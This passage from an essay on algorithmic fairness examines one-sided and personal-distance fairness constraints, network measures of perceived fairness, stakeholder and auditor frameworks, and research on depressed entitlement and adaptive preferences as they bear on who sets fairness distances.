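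In that case, 100 specialists each want a different slice of the cake, and everybody else values all parts equally. Giving each specialist their own slice would produce the highest total value, but the others would envy them. The proof needs only the others to compare themselves with the specialists. If only the specialists compared themselves with the others, each specialist could have a slice and everyone else could have nothing, without any envy. One-way comparison can therefore remove the whole loss of total value caused by envy-freeness, but it does so by excluding the complaints of the people who lose.

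### Perceived fairness in networks

Other researchers use networks to predict who will think a decision unfair. Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian (2020), in *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective*, assume that people form expectations from what happened to their neighbours. Each person x has a decision M(x), which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and a label that says whether they deserved acceptance. E(x) is the average decision among x's neighbours with the same label. The formula is

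f(x) = 1 if M(x) ≥ E(x), and f(x) = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that x perceives the decision as fair. Like the one-sided constraint, it never counts being ahead as a complaint. It resembles a weaker condition from Abebe and colleagues, local proportionality, which requires that people value their own piece at least as much as the average of their neighbours' pieces.

The formula is demanding when decisions are yes or no. An accepted person always perceives fairness, but a rejected person does so only if every neighbour with the same label was also rejected, because a single acceptance raises the average above zero.

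Masrour and colleagues tried the formula on 2,212 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference. They linked papers that shared an author or whose authors had worked together, and used reviewers' average ratings to decide which papers deserved acceptance. The decisions favoured famous authors. Among the papers that deserved acceptance, the conference accepted 88.7% of those with a famous author and 82.5% of the others. Among the rest, it accepted 7.8% of those with a famous author and 6.3% of the others. Yet by the formula, most papers by famous authors would count as cases of perceived unfairness, and most of the others would not.

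Famous authors, the favoured group, have more to complain about because they have more collaborators, so their rejected papers are more likely to have an accepted neighbour in the network. E(x) was close to zero for more than 40% of rejected papers without a famous author, but for only about 10% of those with one. This follows from the formula and isn't evidence of how authors felt, since Masrour and colleagues didn't ask them.

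One recommendation is to widen the neighbourhood to include neighbours of neighbours and beyond. In a connected network where the decision-maker accepts some deserving and some undeserving people, the share of each group that perceives fairness then approaches the group's acceptance rate. This corrects the ranking of the two groups, but the measure no longer provides any information about perception beyond the acceptance rate. It counts everyone who is accepted as perceiving the decision as fair and everyone who is rejected as perceiving it as unfair, even if the decision was a fair lottery.

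In *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, Charpentier (2025) drops the label and lets M(x) be a probability, so people compare themselves with the average of all their neighbours. Actual fairness is defined as statistical parity, here equal acceptance rates in both groups, and perceived fairness can easily differ from it. Suppose a bank accepts two of the four people in each group. In the first group, each rejected person knows an accepted one. In the second, the two rejected people know only each other. Acceptance rates are equal, but only half of the first group perceives fairness, while everyone in the second does.

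One cause of divergence is that popular people may get better outcomes. Suppose one person has a 0.9 chance of a loan and four friends, each of whom has a 0.4 chance and knows only that person. The average chance is 0.5, but if we count each person once for every friend who sees them, it is 0.65. Charpentier shows that the difference between the two averages equals the covariance between people's chances and their number of links, divided by the average number of links. In this example, the four friends perceive unfairness but the popular person doesn't.

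Another cause Charpentier proposes is homophily, the tendency of people to know members of their own group. In the paper's theorem, the gap between the two groups' perceptions grows in proportion to homophily even under statistical parity. But Charpentier concedes in a remark after the theorem that the homophily term disappears when the groups have equal average chances. Any remaining gap must come from a difference in how the chances are spread within each group, or from a connection between popularity and success.

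Charpentier reports that in simulated networks of 400 people, the perceived gap rises with homophily while the actual gap stays close to zero. However, the published formula draws 70% of each person's outcome from a distribution whose mean is 2/3 for one group and 1/3 for the other. That alone makes the groups' average outcomes differ by about 0.23, so the simulation doesn't test what happens under parity.

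Both models use mutual links, though Masrour and colleagues say theirs extends easily to directed networks. Direction could make a large difference. If the four friends in the last example no longer compared themselves with the popular person, they would have nobody to envy, but their chances of a loan would be just as low. Charpentier suggests that institutions could reduce perceived discrimination without changing any decisions, by publishing comparative statistics or encouraging more varied contacts. A bank could also reduce it by hiding successful applicants, and Masrour and colleagues warn that decision-makers could exploit local comparisons in this way to make biased decisions look fair.

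## Stakeholders who say who should be treated at least as well as whom

Jung and colleagues build fairness constraints from the judgments of stakeholders, who may be people affected by the decisions or outsiders who inspect them. An outsider inspecting a bank's decisions can see the successful applicants, whom the bank can hide from the people it refuses. A stakeholder looks at two people's files and says how one person's treatment should compare with the other's, without having to define fairness or measure similarity.

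### Four answers about a pair

For each pair, A and B, a stakeholder chooses one of four answers:

- A and B should receive the same treatment.
- A should do at least as well as B.
- B should do at least as well as A.
- The decision-maker may treat A and B differently without any limit.

Jung and colleagues give an example from the 2018 US Open final, in which the umpire penalized Serena Williams for what she said to him. Another tennis player, James Blake, tweeted that he had said worse without a penalty and that Williams deserved at least the informal warning he had sometimes received. In his view, then, Williams should be treated at least as well as Blake, which rules out treating her more harshly than him but allows the umpire to be more lenient with her.

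The framework records the answers as ordered pairs (x, x′), meaning that x′ should do at least as well as x. Blake's tweet becomes (Blake, Williams). A stakeholder who wants both players treated the same contributes (Blake, Williams) and (Williams, Blake), because if each does at least as well as the other, they do equally well. A stakeholder who wants no limit contributes neither pair. The answers don't have to be consistent, and different stakeholders may contradict each other.

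Jung and colleagues describe their framework as more general than the symmetric constraints of Dwork and colleagues, because a stakeholder can say that one person should be treated at least as well as another without saying the reverse. The framework is less general in another respect, because a stakeholder can't say how large a gap in treatment would be acceptable. Jung and colleagues believe these judgments are easier to obtain than distances between people.

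If every answer has to hold to within the same tolerance γ, the framework is the one-sided constraint with a distance of either γ or 1 in each direction. The distance from Williams to Blake is γ, because he may be ahead of her by at most that much. The distance from Blake to Williams is 1, which sets no limit. The regulator's distances for Ana and Ben, 0.05 in one direction and 0.20 in the other, don't fit this format because both set limits and the limits differ.

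The stakeholders only compare people and never say that somebody deserves a good outcome. Jung and colleagues leave that judgment to the learning algorithm because they take fairness to be about whether people are treated equally, and justice to be about whether they are treated correctly. They illustrate the difference with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s. He reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everybody else.

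### Two tolerances

The framework can relax the stakeholders' demands in two ways. One is a tolerance, γ, which applies to each pair separately. Suppose γ is 0.1, and Blake escapes a penalty 80% of the time and Williams 50% of the time. The gap of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance by 0.2.

A second tolerance, η, limits the average of these excesses, weighted by how many stakeholders object. The algorithm looks for the mixture of classifiers with the fewest errors that satisfies

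M(i) − M(j) ≤ γ + α_ij for every ordered pair,

(1/|A|) Σ w_ij α_ij ≤ η.

Here M(i) is i's chance of the good outcome, and α_ij is the excess for the pair and can't be negative. The weight w_ij is the share of stakeholders who want j to do at least as well as i, and |A| is the number of ordered pairs they judged. Suppose half of them want Williams to do at least as well as Blake, and 70% want her to do at least as well as John McEnroe, who escapes a penalty 90% of the time. With γ = 0 and six ordered pairs, the average is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4)/6, or about 0.072. The umpire therefore narrowly fails if η is 0.07.

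The weights preserve direction even when stakeholders disagree. If 60% want Williams to do at least as well as Blake and 40% want the reverse, a lead of 0.10 for Blake adds 0.06 to the sum, while the same lead for Williams adds 0.04.

Averaging also weakens the protection individual fairness is supposed to give. Suppose stakeholders judge 1,000 ordered pairs and η is 0.01. The sum may then reach 10, so with γ = 0 the algorithm could give ten pairs the largest possible gap even if every stakeholder objected to all ten. Setting η to zero prevents this, but the algorithm must then respect every pair that even one stakeholder named.

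Jung and colleagues solve the problem by treating it as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other sets a penalty for each violation. If Blake is too far ahead of Williams, the second player raises the penalty for that violation. That makes a good outcome for Blake count more against the classifier and one for Williams count less, and the first player retrains the classifier with these new weights. Jung and colleagues prove that the average of the classifiers approaches the best solution and that, with enough data, the level of unfairness in the sample is close to that in the population. Neither proof assumes anything about how the stakeholders' answers relate to one another, so both hold for ordered answers.

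### A study with 43 students

Jung and colleagues tried the method on records of 5,829 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had collected to analyse COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. 46% of the defendants were arrested again within two years. Each of 43 undergraduates compared 50 random pairs of defendants. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and the severity of the current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended.

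The students could say whether the two defendants in each pair should be treated equally, but not that one should be treated at least as well as the other. The study therefore provides no evidence about how often people want an ordered constraint, which is the feature that distinguishes the framework from symmetric individual fairness.

The study shows how much people differ. The algorithm fitted a separate model to each student's answers, with η = 0 and various values of γ. For some students, the models could greatly reduce unfairness with little loss of accuracy, but other students' answers could be satisfied only by moving towards random predictions, with the greatest possible loss of accuracy.

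The most accurate unconstrained model misclassified 32% of the defendants, and the least accurate constrained model misclassified 50%. The second figure probably overstates the accuracy lost to fairness, because a model that predicted no arrests would misclassify only 46% and satisfy every request for equal treatment. The constrained model may have done worse than that because the algorithm trains its classifiers with a heuristic.

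Students who asked for equal treatment more often tended to get less accurate models, with a correlation of about 0.69 at γ = 0.3. But among students who made about 16 requests, the error rates differed by up to almost eight percentage points. Error had a weaker correlation, about 0.49, with the number of requests that paired a defendant who reoffended with one who did not, even though equal treatment forces an error on each such pair. Jung and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy depends on which pairs a student chooses.

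The students made 1,432 requests, about 33 each. When the algorithm was allowed to violate the requests by 25% on average, it matched the accuracy of the unconstrained model. Jung and colleagues infer that about a quarter of the requests cause all the difficulty. A model that gives definite predictions treats any two people either identically or oppositely. For such a model, an average violation of 25% would mean that the most accurate model already satisfied three-quarters of the requests, which may make the result less surprising.

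Enforcing the students' answers more strictly was also associated with a smaller difference in false positive rates between African-American and white defendants, but this association was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. These results don't show what defendants would consider fair. Jung and colleagues say the results shouldn't guide any change to COMPAS, because the students had no stake in it, and suggest that future researchers ask inmates.

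### Auditors who react to decisions

The students judged pairs of people before seeing any predictions, whereas an auditor reacts to proposed decisions. In each round of the model by Bechavod and colleagues, a bank adopts a lending policy, k applicants arrive, the auditor reports at most one unfair pair, and the bank adjusts its policy. An earlier model by Stephen Gillen and others required the auditor to report every unfair pair and assumed that the judgments followed a Mahalanobis distance. Bechavod and colleagues dropped both conditions.

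The auditor reports x and x′ if

π(x) − π(x′) > d(x, x′) + α,

where π(x) is x's chance of a loan, d is the auditor's own distance and α is a tolerance. Unlike Ilvento's arbiter, the auditor never has to put a number on the distance. These papers write the person who is ahead first, so d(x, x′) limits x's lead over x′, the reverse of the order in the one-sided constraint. The order makes no difference if the distance is symmetric, as the papers assume.

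The bank learns from complaints by adding false examples to its data. If the auditor says that Ben is too far ahead of Ana, the bank adds copies of Ben's file marked "will not repay" and the same number of copies of Ana's marked "will repay". An ordinary learning algorithm with no built-in fairness rule then lowers Ben's chance and raises Ana's. The bank adds at least (k + 1)/ε copies of each file, where k is the number of applicants per round and ε is a safety margin. With ten applicants per round and ε = 0.1, each complaint adds at least 110 copies of each file.

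### How a panel acts like one auditor

A single auditor may be biased, and the variation among the students suggests that the choice of auditor could matter a great deal. Bechavod and Roth therefore use a panel. The share of its members who must object before it reports a pair can be low enough for a single objection to suffice, or high enough to require unanimity. The bank can also apply several different thresholds to the same objections to see how each would affect accuracy. (Their paper is about "one-sided feedback", which means that a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This has nothing to do with the one-sided constraint.)

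Bechavod extends the method to any monotone rule for combining auditors' objections. A rule is monotone if an additional objection can never turn an unfair pair into a fair one. For example, a monotone rule could report a pair as unfair if auditor 3 objects or if at least four of five auditors object. A rule that reported a pair only if exactly one auditor objected would not be monotone, because a second objection would make the pair count as fair.

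Suppose the five auditors would accept the following leads, with α = 0. The numbers differ by direction, which the papers don't allow:

| Auditor | Ben's largest acceptable lead over Ana | Ana's largest acceptable lead over Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

As Ben's lead grows, the auditors always object in the order 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, so only six of the 32 combinations of objections are possible, including no objections. Because the rule is monotone, the panel's verdict can change only once, from fair to unfair. It changes when auditor 3 objects, at a lead of 0.15. The panel's verdict on Ben's lead therefore always matches auditor 3's, whatever policy the bank adopts.

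Bechavod and Roth proved this result, the pivotal-auditor lemma, for panels that require a given share of objections, and Bechavod proved it for monotone rules in general. The pivotal auditor can change from pair to pair, because somebody who is strict about Ana and Ben may be lenient about Ben and Chloe. The lemma means that a panel has a definite limit for each lead, even if nobody on it knows the limit.

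Finding the violations can still take the panel a lot of work. If one objection is enough, each auditor needs to report only one unfair pair. Under a majority rule, auditors have to list all their objections. Otherwise, three auditors might each report a different pair, and the panel would miss a fourth pair that all three objected to.

### How many mistakes and violations

In the theorems, the bank's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the most accurate fixed policy that would have avoided every objection. With a good algorithm, both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation grow more slowly than the total number of rounds, T, so extra mistakes and violations become rare in the long run.

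The table shows how the guarantees grow, using the figures that Bechavod gives for the new and earlier algorithms. The numbers in brackets are for a million rounds and ignore all other factors in the bounds:

| Year | Whose repayment the bank observes | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Every applicant's | T^(7/9) (46,000) | T^(7/9) (46,000) |
| 2024 | Every applicant's | T^(1/2) (1,000) | T^(3/4) (32,000) |
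| 2022 | Only borrowers' | T^(41/45) (293,000) | T^(41/45) (293,000) |
| 2024 | Only borrowers' | T^(2/3) (10,000) | T^(5/6) (100,000) |

A bank that observes every applicant's repayment can also accept more mistakes in return for fewer violations, and can keep both to T^(2/3).

The revised version of the paper by Bechavod and colleagues gives a better bound, T^(1/2) for both quantities, but it assumes that some consistently fair policy made no more mistakes than the bank did over the rounds without a violation. Without this assumption, the bank could do unusually well in those rounds and use the gain to offset violations in others. Bechavod deals with this problem by raising the penalty for unfairness as complaints accumulate, instead of fixing it in advance.

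These guarantees describe the very long run. The bound on violations also grows with the number of applicants per round and shrinks as the tolerance α increases. With ten applicants per round and α = 0.1, the bound doesn't fall below the number of rounds until there have been at least ten billion rounds, even if every other factor is 1. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but Bechavod reports no experiments.

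The auditors also compare only people who apply in the same round. If the bank refuses someone in one round and accepts a similar person in the next, that doesn't count as a violation, and a bank that decided on one applicant at a time could never violate the constraint.

### Whether the proofs need symmetry

All three auditor papers require symmetric distances, but their main results also hold for asymmetric ones. The proof of the pivotal-auditor lemma ranks the auditors by how large a lead they would accept for one particular person over another, and never uses their limits for the opposite lead. If distances are symmetric, the same auditor is pivotal in both directions, but nothing later in the argument depends on this. In the example above, auditor 3 is pivotal for Ben's lead, with a limit of 0.15. Auditor 2 is pivotal for Ana's lead, because four auditors object once it exceeds 0.25,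 before auditor 3 does. The panel as a whole therefore acts like an asymmetric distance.

The bounds on regret and violations also use only one direction. Suppose the panel reports that Ben is too far ahead of Ana. His lead under the bank's policy must then exceed 0.15 + α. His lead under the fair policy used for comparison in the proof is at most 0.15 + α − ε, so his lead under the bank's policy is larger by more than ε, which is enough for the algorithm to make progress. The argument requires no assumption about how far Ana may be ahead of Ben.

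The auditor doesn't have to say who is ahead. Bechavod notes that the bank can work this out from the chances it assigned, and this remains true for an asymmetric distance. The limit on a lead is never negative, so only the person with the higher chance can be too far ahead.

Symmetry does matter in one part of the 2020 paper. Bechavod and colleagues prove that if applicants are random draws from a population, the average of the bank's policies is approximately fair for almost all pairs. They define fairness by the absolute gap, |π(x) − π(x′)|, while the auditor checks how far one applicant is ahead of the other in a given direction. If the distance is asymmetric, the absolute gap must stay within the smaller of the two limits, as in the two-sided constraint. The definition can then count a violation that the auditor does not object to, so a lack of complaints would no longer show that the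 policy was fair.

Replacing the absolute gap with a directed one throughout fixes the problem. The proof divides each round's applicants into separate pairs and calculates the chance that at least one pair has a violation. This also works if the pairs are ordered, and the step that averages the policies works for directed gaps too.

The proofs do need distances that are never negative, so that treating everybody alike is always fair. They also assume that an auditor who objects to a lead would object to any larger one. Without this assumption, the auditors wouldn't start objecting in a fixed order, and the lemma would fail. The assumption seems reasonable for a careful auditor, but people who review hundreds of files may not be that consistent.

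Without symmetry, the auditor model can express the ordered answers of Jung and colleagues. A stakeholder who wants Ana to do at least as well as Ben is an auditor who accepts any lead for Ana but no lead for Ben beyond the tolerance α. The symmetric model cannot represent this auditor, because someone who rejected every lead for Ben beyond α would also have to reject every such lead for Ana.

### When the applicants are the auditors

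The auditors in these papers are third parties, such as the financial experts and ethicists whom Bechavod suggests a government lender might hire. They judge every pair and have nothing to gain from the result. An applicant with a personal distance compares only their own treatment with other people's. Blake doesn't quite fit either group, because he compared Williams with himself but had received the better treatment.

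Bechavod's theorem allows a different panel of any size in each round, so the panel could consist of that round's applicants. Suppose the panel reports a pair if at least one member objects. Ana objects if Ben is ahead of her by more than 0.05, and Ben objects if Ana is ahead of him by more than 0.20. Neither objects to being ahead or to gaps between other people. The pivotal auditor for each pair is then whoever is behind, and the panel enforces the one-sided constraint with personal distances, up to the tolerance α. Each applicant needs to name at most one person who is too far ahead of them.

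This works only if the auditors' distances can be asymmetric. Ana objects when Ben is more than 0.05 ahead of her, but never when she is ahead of him. If her distance had to be symmetric, she would also have to object to being more than 0.05 ahead of Ben, and the panel would enforce the two-sided constraint instead. The main proofs don't need symmetry, and requiring it would exclude anyone who complains only on their own behalf.

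Other ways of combining judgments would give applicants' complaints little or no effect. Under a majority rule, an applicant who alone objected to their own treatment would always be outvoted. In the framework of Jung and colleagues, a complaint's weight is the share of stakeholders who make it. If 1,000 applicants each spoke only for themselves, every complaint would have a weight of 0.001, and a small η would let the algorithm ignore most of them.

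Applicants would also need to see other people's files and chances of a loan before they could object. A bank can ask a few hired auditors to keep this information confidential, but can't easily show it to every applicant.

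## Personal distances that conflict, are misreported or reflect low expectations

Suppose a bank can keep applicants' files confidential while letting each applicant set their own distances. The bank could still make decisions if those distances conflicted, because giving everyone the same treatment satisfies any set of distances. But each distance also restricts what other people can receive, and the person who reports it has a stake in the result.

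### Claiming to resemble everybody

Under the one-sided constraint, nobody may have a higher chance of a loan than an applicant who reports a distance of zero to everybody. If all applicants do this, they must all have the same chance, however different they are.

In the earlier table, Ana puts Ben at 0.05 and Chloe at 0.30, Ben puts Ana at 0.20 and Chloe at 0.10, and Chloe puts Ana at 0.30 and Ben at 0.25. The bank expects to earn $100 by lending to Ana and $20 by lending to Ben, and to lose $90 by lending to Chloe. If these reports are honest, the bank's best procedure gives Ana a loan for certain, Ben a 95% chance and Chloe a 70% chance, for an expected profit of $56.

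Suppose Chloe reports zero for both of the others. The bank then can't treat either of them better than her, so it does best by lending to all three, and its profit falls to $30. Her report alone is enough to produce the constant rule. Ana would have gained nothing from the same lie, because the bank wasn't going to treat anyone better than her. The temptation to lie is strongest for people who expect to come last, who are also the people who most need the constraint's protection.

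Overclaiming can also hurt others without helping the person who does it. If the bank expects to lose $150 on Chloe instead of $90, and everyone reports honestly, its best procedure gives Ana a 30% chance of a loan, Ben 25% and Chloe none. If Chloe reports zeros instead, the bank stops lending, so Ana and Ben lose their chances and Chloe still has none.

Four remedies seem worth comparing. Some of them need an official distance, so suppose a regulator puts Ana and Ben 0.10 apart, Ben and Chloe 0.20 apart, and Ana and Chloe 0.30 apart. The table returns to the $90 loss and shows what happens if all three applicants claim as much protection as the rule allows:

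| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Profit | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy, honest reports | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | $56 | Nothing |
| No remedy | 1 | 1 | 1 | $30 | Nothing |
| Each person's distances must total at least 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $30 | The total |
| People may name only those within 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $30 | The official distance and the radius |
| No distance below half the official one | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | $42.50 | The official distance and the fraction |
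| Median of the applicant's answer and two judges' | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | $55 | Who the judges are |

The minimum total is meant to cap how much protection one person can claim, but it fails because people can choose who gets the larger distances. Chloe can report zero for Ana and the whole 0.30 for Ben. She loses nothing by doing this, since Ana's own report keeps Ben within 0.05 of Ana, and Ana can't be ahead of Chloe.

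A radius, like the one Chakrabarti and colleagues use for similarity sets, lets Chloe name Ben but not Ana. If only Chloe overclaims, the bank gives her and Ben an 80% chance each, and Ana keeps her loan. Chloe's claim therefore reduces Ben's chance but not Ana's, although Ana is further ahead of her. If Ben also reports zero for Ana, she can't be ahead of him and he can't be ahead of Chloe, so all three have equal chances again. A radius prevents this only if it splits the applicants into groups whose members can't name anyone outside their own group.

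A floor works better, but if everybody overclaims, every personal distance falls to that minimum, and the bank is back to ordinary individual fairness with half the official distance. Since the official distance is symmetric, the personal ones stay asymmetric only where somebody asks for less than they could get. A regulator could avoid this by making the floor asymmetric, for example by basing it on the merit distance.

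The median gives the applicant even less influence. In the example, the two judges agree with the regulator and with each other, so Chloe's answer has no effect. If one judge had put Ana at 0.20 from Chloe's position and the other at 0.30, an answer of zero would have given Chloe 0.20, the stricter judge's figure. The judges could still produce an asymmetric distance by asking what a reasonable person in Chloe's position would accept, but that would be a shared distance set by a panel, with a small allowance for her own opinion.

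### Asking for too little

An applicant can also report distances that are too large. If Chloe has grown used to refusals and doubles her honest distances, to 0.60 from Ana and 0.50 from Ben, her chance of a loan falls from 70% to 40%. The bank's profit rises from $56 to $82, so the bank has a motive to encourage low expectations. The panel of judges is the only remedy for overclaiming that would also help her, since the others just prevent small distances.

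The best-known evidence that people may ask for too little comes from experiments on pay. Major, McFarlin and Gagnon (1984) asked men and women to pay themselves, in private, what they considered fair for a fixed amount of work. *Gender Differences in Entitlement* (O'Brien, Major and Gilbert, 2012) reports that for 20 minutes of clerical work the men took more than $3 on average and the women less than $2. In a second experiment, everybody received $4 in advance and did as much work as they thought fair in return. The women worked longer, did more and made fewer mistakes. Psychologists call this pattern depressed entitlement.

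In *An Experimental Replication of the Depressed-Entitlement Effect Among Women* (1997), John Jost repeated the pay experiment with 64 women and 68 men, all Yale undergraduates. The students wrote an essay about shopping for computers and later said how much they would pay an author for it. The women named amounts 18% lower than the men did, according to Stanford GSB (1998), the business school where Jost taught. Independent judges found no difference in quality between the men's and women's essays.

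Later results are less consistent. O'Brien and colleagues had 79 students spend 20 minutes circling every "e" in a text about environmental regulations, then let them take up to $5 as a bonus. Men took $3.79 on average and women $2.73, although the women had completed more sections (7.8 versus 6.4) with equal accuracy. But in their other study, 53 students named the lowest hourly wage they would accept for an imaginary summer job, and the men's and women's answers did not differ significantly overall.

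Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2019), in *Depressed entitlement and the reproduction of the gender pay gap*, asked 95 German couples how much money they would want for ten more minutes of office work. The person with the lowest demand in each session got the job and received the second-lowest amount demanded, which gave everybody a reason to answer honestly. Women asked for €6.02 on average and men for €7.41, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.336) and the medians were equal. A few very high demands, including one man's €100, probably account for much of the gap in the averages.

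The gap between men and women may also come from men asking for too much. In the bonus study, O'Brien and colleagues had some of the students unscramble sentences suggesting that success reflects merit. Men who did this said they deserved $11.47 an hour, compared with $8.61 for men who unscrambled neutral sentences. The women's answers hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues take this as support for the view that the gap may come more from men's high sense of entitlement than from women's low one. If the same is true of distances, the more privileged applicants would overclaim while the others answered honestly, and a floor would be the right remedy.

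These experiments measured money, not perceived similarity, so they can't show what distances people would report. O'Brien and colleagues cite a more closely related finding, that women tend to compare their pay with other women's and men with other men's. A woman who puts other women at a distance of 0.05 and men at 0.60 has strong protection against falling behind women, who may be paid as badly as she is, but little against falling behind men.

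The psychologist Faye Crosby found that even people who recognize an injustice may not think it affects them. She surveyed adults in a Boston suburb, including 182 men and 163 women with jobs. Most of the women knew that employers treated women unfairly, but only 13 felt that both they and women in general were shortchanged, according to Deborah Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination*. Crosby and her colleagues call this the denial of personal disadvantage. It is a serious problem for any rule that relies on disadvantaged people to complain, because they may believe their own treatment is fair.

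### Showing people what others receive

Information about others seems to correct much of the underclaiming. In the first experiment by Major and colleagues, women paid themselves less than men only when they had no information about what others had taken. *The Role of Status in Producing Depressed Entitlement* (Hogue and Yoder, 2003) also tested 180 students under conditions that raised women's status, such as by presenting women as good at the task. O'Brien and colleagues cite this study as evidence that raising women's view of their own status can remove the gap.

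The strongest evidence comes from Roussille (2024), *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, which studied more than 110,000 candidates on Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers where everybody must state the salary they want. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés. In 2018 the site stopped leaving the salary box empty for software engineers in San Francisco and began filling in the median offer to candidates with the same job title, location and experience. The gaps in requested and offered salaries disappeared, and women received no fewer offers than before. Roussille thinks the most likely explanation is that women had underestimated what the market would pay them.

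A bank could do the same by filling in a typical value for each distance as a default and letting the applicant change it. Hired.com based its default on offers to men and women together. If a woman's default were based only on what other women had reported, it would repeat their low expectations. Whoever chose the default would also have much of the influence of a regulator who set the distance directly.

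A simpler option is a ceiling. The bank could use the smaller of the applicant's distance and the official one, so that personal distances could add protection but never remove it. Chloe's inflated distances would then become 0.30 and 0.20, and her chance could not fall more than 0.30 below Ana's. But if the bank used both the ceiling and the floor, applicants could only choose distances from half the official distance up to the full official distance.

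### Whether a low claim counts as consent

A bank that applies a ceiling overrules people who sincerely think that others should be far ahead of them, and it isn't obvious that it should. Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences, which the political theorist Jon Elster introduced with the fable of the fox and the grapes in *Sour Grapes* (1983, online edition 2016). The fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He holds this preference because he can't have the grapes, so it is a poor justification for denying him any, even if going without them is no loss by his own preferences. In the same way, if Chloe reports a large distance because banks have always refused her, a bank can't use that distance to justify refusing her again.

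Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, distinguishes between having the last word over one's own life and living by one's own deep commitments, both of which people value. He argues that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous than others, so consent based on them has less force. His political conclusions are tentative, partly because having the last word still matters. A ceiling takes the last word away from Chloe, which is a real loss if she has thought carefully about her answer.

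The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) that whether unjust pressure spoils consent depends on how that pressure formed the preference. Someone may come to want little for themselves because their family punished them for wanting more. Someone else may think a life without work is worthless because they have never heard another view. Pettigrew thinks consent carries less weight in both cases, because the first person had little room to decide for themselves and the second lacked the information to do so. He contrasts them with Holt, who has a child under unfair pressure but comes to value being a parent by looking after the child every day. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective.

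On this view, a woman who reports a large distance between herself and well-paid men because nobody has told her what they earn resembles the person who has never heard another view. A woman who is familiar with their work and pay, and still thinks their jobs are very different from hers, is closer to Holt. Both women give a bank the same number. The bank could partly tell them apart by giving them both the relevant information and asking again, though this would not help someone who had learned to ask for little out of fear.

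Correcting people's answers is also risky. Begon warns in *Disability, rationality, and justice* that it is unjust to routinely distrust what disadvantaged groups report about their own lives, although accepting every report may leave oppression unrecognized. A ceiling avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to everyone, so the bank doesn't have to decide whose judgment is defective.

### Prejudice

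Suppose Chloe belongs to a minority, and Ben, out of prejudice, raises his distance to her from 0.10 to 0.90. Under the one-sided constraint, this loosens only the limit on how far she may be ahead of him, so his prejudice weakens only his own protection. His lead over her is still limited to 0.25, which is Chloe's distance to him. This is an advantage over an official distance, where a regulator's prejudice could loosen the limit on Ben's lead over Chloe.

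The advantage depends on putting the two people in the correct order in the constraint. The multiplicative form and the auditor papers put the person who is ahead first. If a bank used personal distances in those formulas without changing the order, Ben's distance of 0.90 would allow him a very large lead over Chloe, and the most prejudiced applicants would have the loosest limits on their own leads.

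Ben's prejudice can still affect other people through chains. His honest answer had limited Chloe's lead over Ana to 0.15. Once he reports 0.90, the limit rises back to Ana's own figure of 0.30, so Ana loses protection because of an opinion she doesn't share.

Prejudice does more harm when it leads someone to report a small distance. If Ben thinks nobody from Chloe's group should ever be ahead of him, he can report zero for all of them and larger distances for everybody else. The constraint would then forbid the bank from treating any of them better than him. A floor on the distances limits the damage, but it is better to test his answers for bias. The bank could show him two files that differ only in race and reject his distances if he gave different answers for the two. An authority would again have to decide which traits the test covers.

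Combining several judges makes prejudice more dangerous, because other people's views of Chloe then affect her own distances. If two of the three judges think that somebody like Chloe is nothing like Ana, the median loosens the limit on Ana's lead, even if Chloe disagrees. So the remedy that worked best against overclaiming removes the main protection that personal distances offer against bias.

### What a bank could ask people

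With n applicants, there are n(n − 1) personal distances, so 1,000 applicants would have to give 999,000 numbers, or 999 each. At ten seconds per answer, each applicant would need almost three hours, and they would have to answer again whenever somebody new applied. The answers would also be rough, since changing the wording of a similarity question can move the average by about 0.05.

The least demanding alternative is to ask each applicant for one number, a multiplier for the official distance. If Ana chooses 0.5 and Ben chooses 1, an official distance of 0.20 becomes 0.10 from Ana to Ben and 0.20 from Ben to Ana. The result can be asymmetric, and it covers future applicants too. But Ana can't say that she resembles Ben more than the regulator thinks and Chloe less.

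She could say this if the bank asked applicants how much each feature should count. With five features, 1,000 applicants would supply 5,000 numbers, and a formula would use them to calculate the distances. One person might give most weight to income and another to years of steady work. Applicants could still manipulate the formula by giving no weight to the features on which they do badly, so the bank would need to set minimum weights, which work much like the floor.

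The auditor model needs no numbers, because each applicant only has to name somebody who is too far ahead of them. This takes the least work, but it brings back the confidentiality problem. It also relies on people noticing their own disadvantage, which most of the women in Crosby's survey did not do.

### Explaining a decision and disputing it

Personal distances make a decision easy to explain to the person who is behind. The bank can tell Chloe that she accepted a lead of 0.30 for Ana, and that Ana's lead is 0.30. If Ana's lead is larger than the one Chloe accepted, Chloe has a clear complaint.

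The decision is much harder to explain to someone whose chance the constraint lowers. When Chloe alone overclaimed under the 0.25 radius, Ben's chance fell from 95% to 80% because she said she was just like him. Ben can check whether the bank applied her answer correctly, but he cannot show that the answer is wrong, because it describes how she sees him. Under an official distance, he could at least argue that the regulator had given some feature too much weight.

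Chains make this worse, because the limit on one applicant may come from the reports of several strangers. A bank could list the reports in the chain, but that would reveal what those people said about one another. It could remove the names, but in a small group Ben might still guess who had claimed to resemble him.

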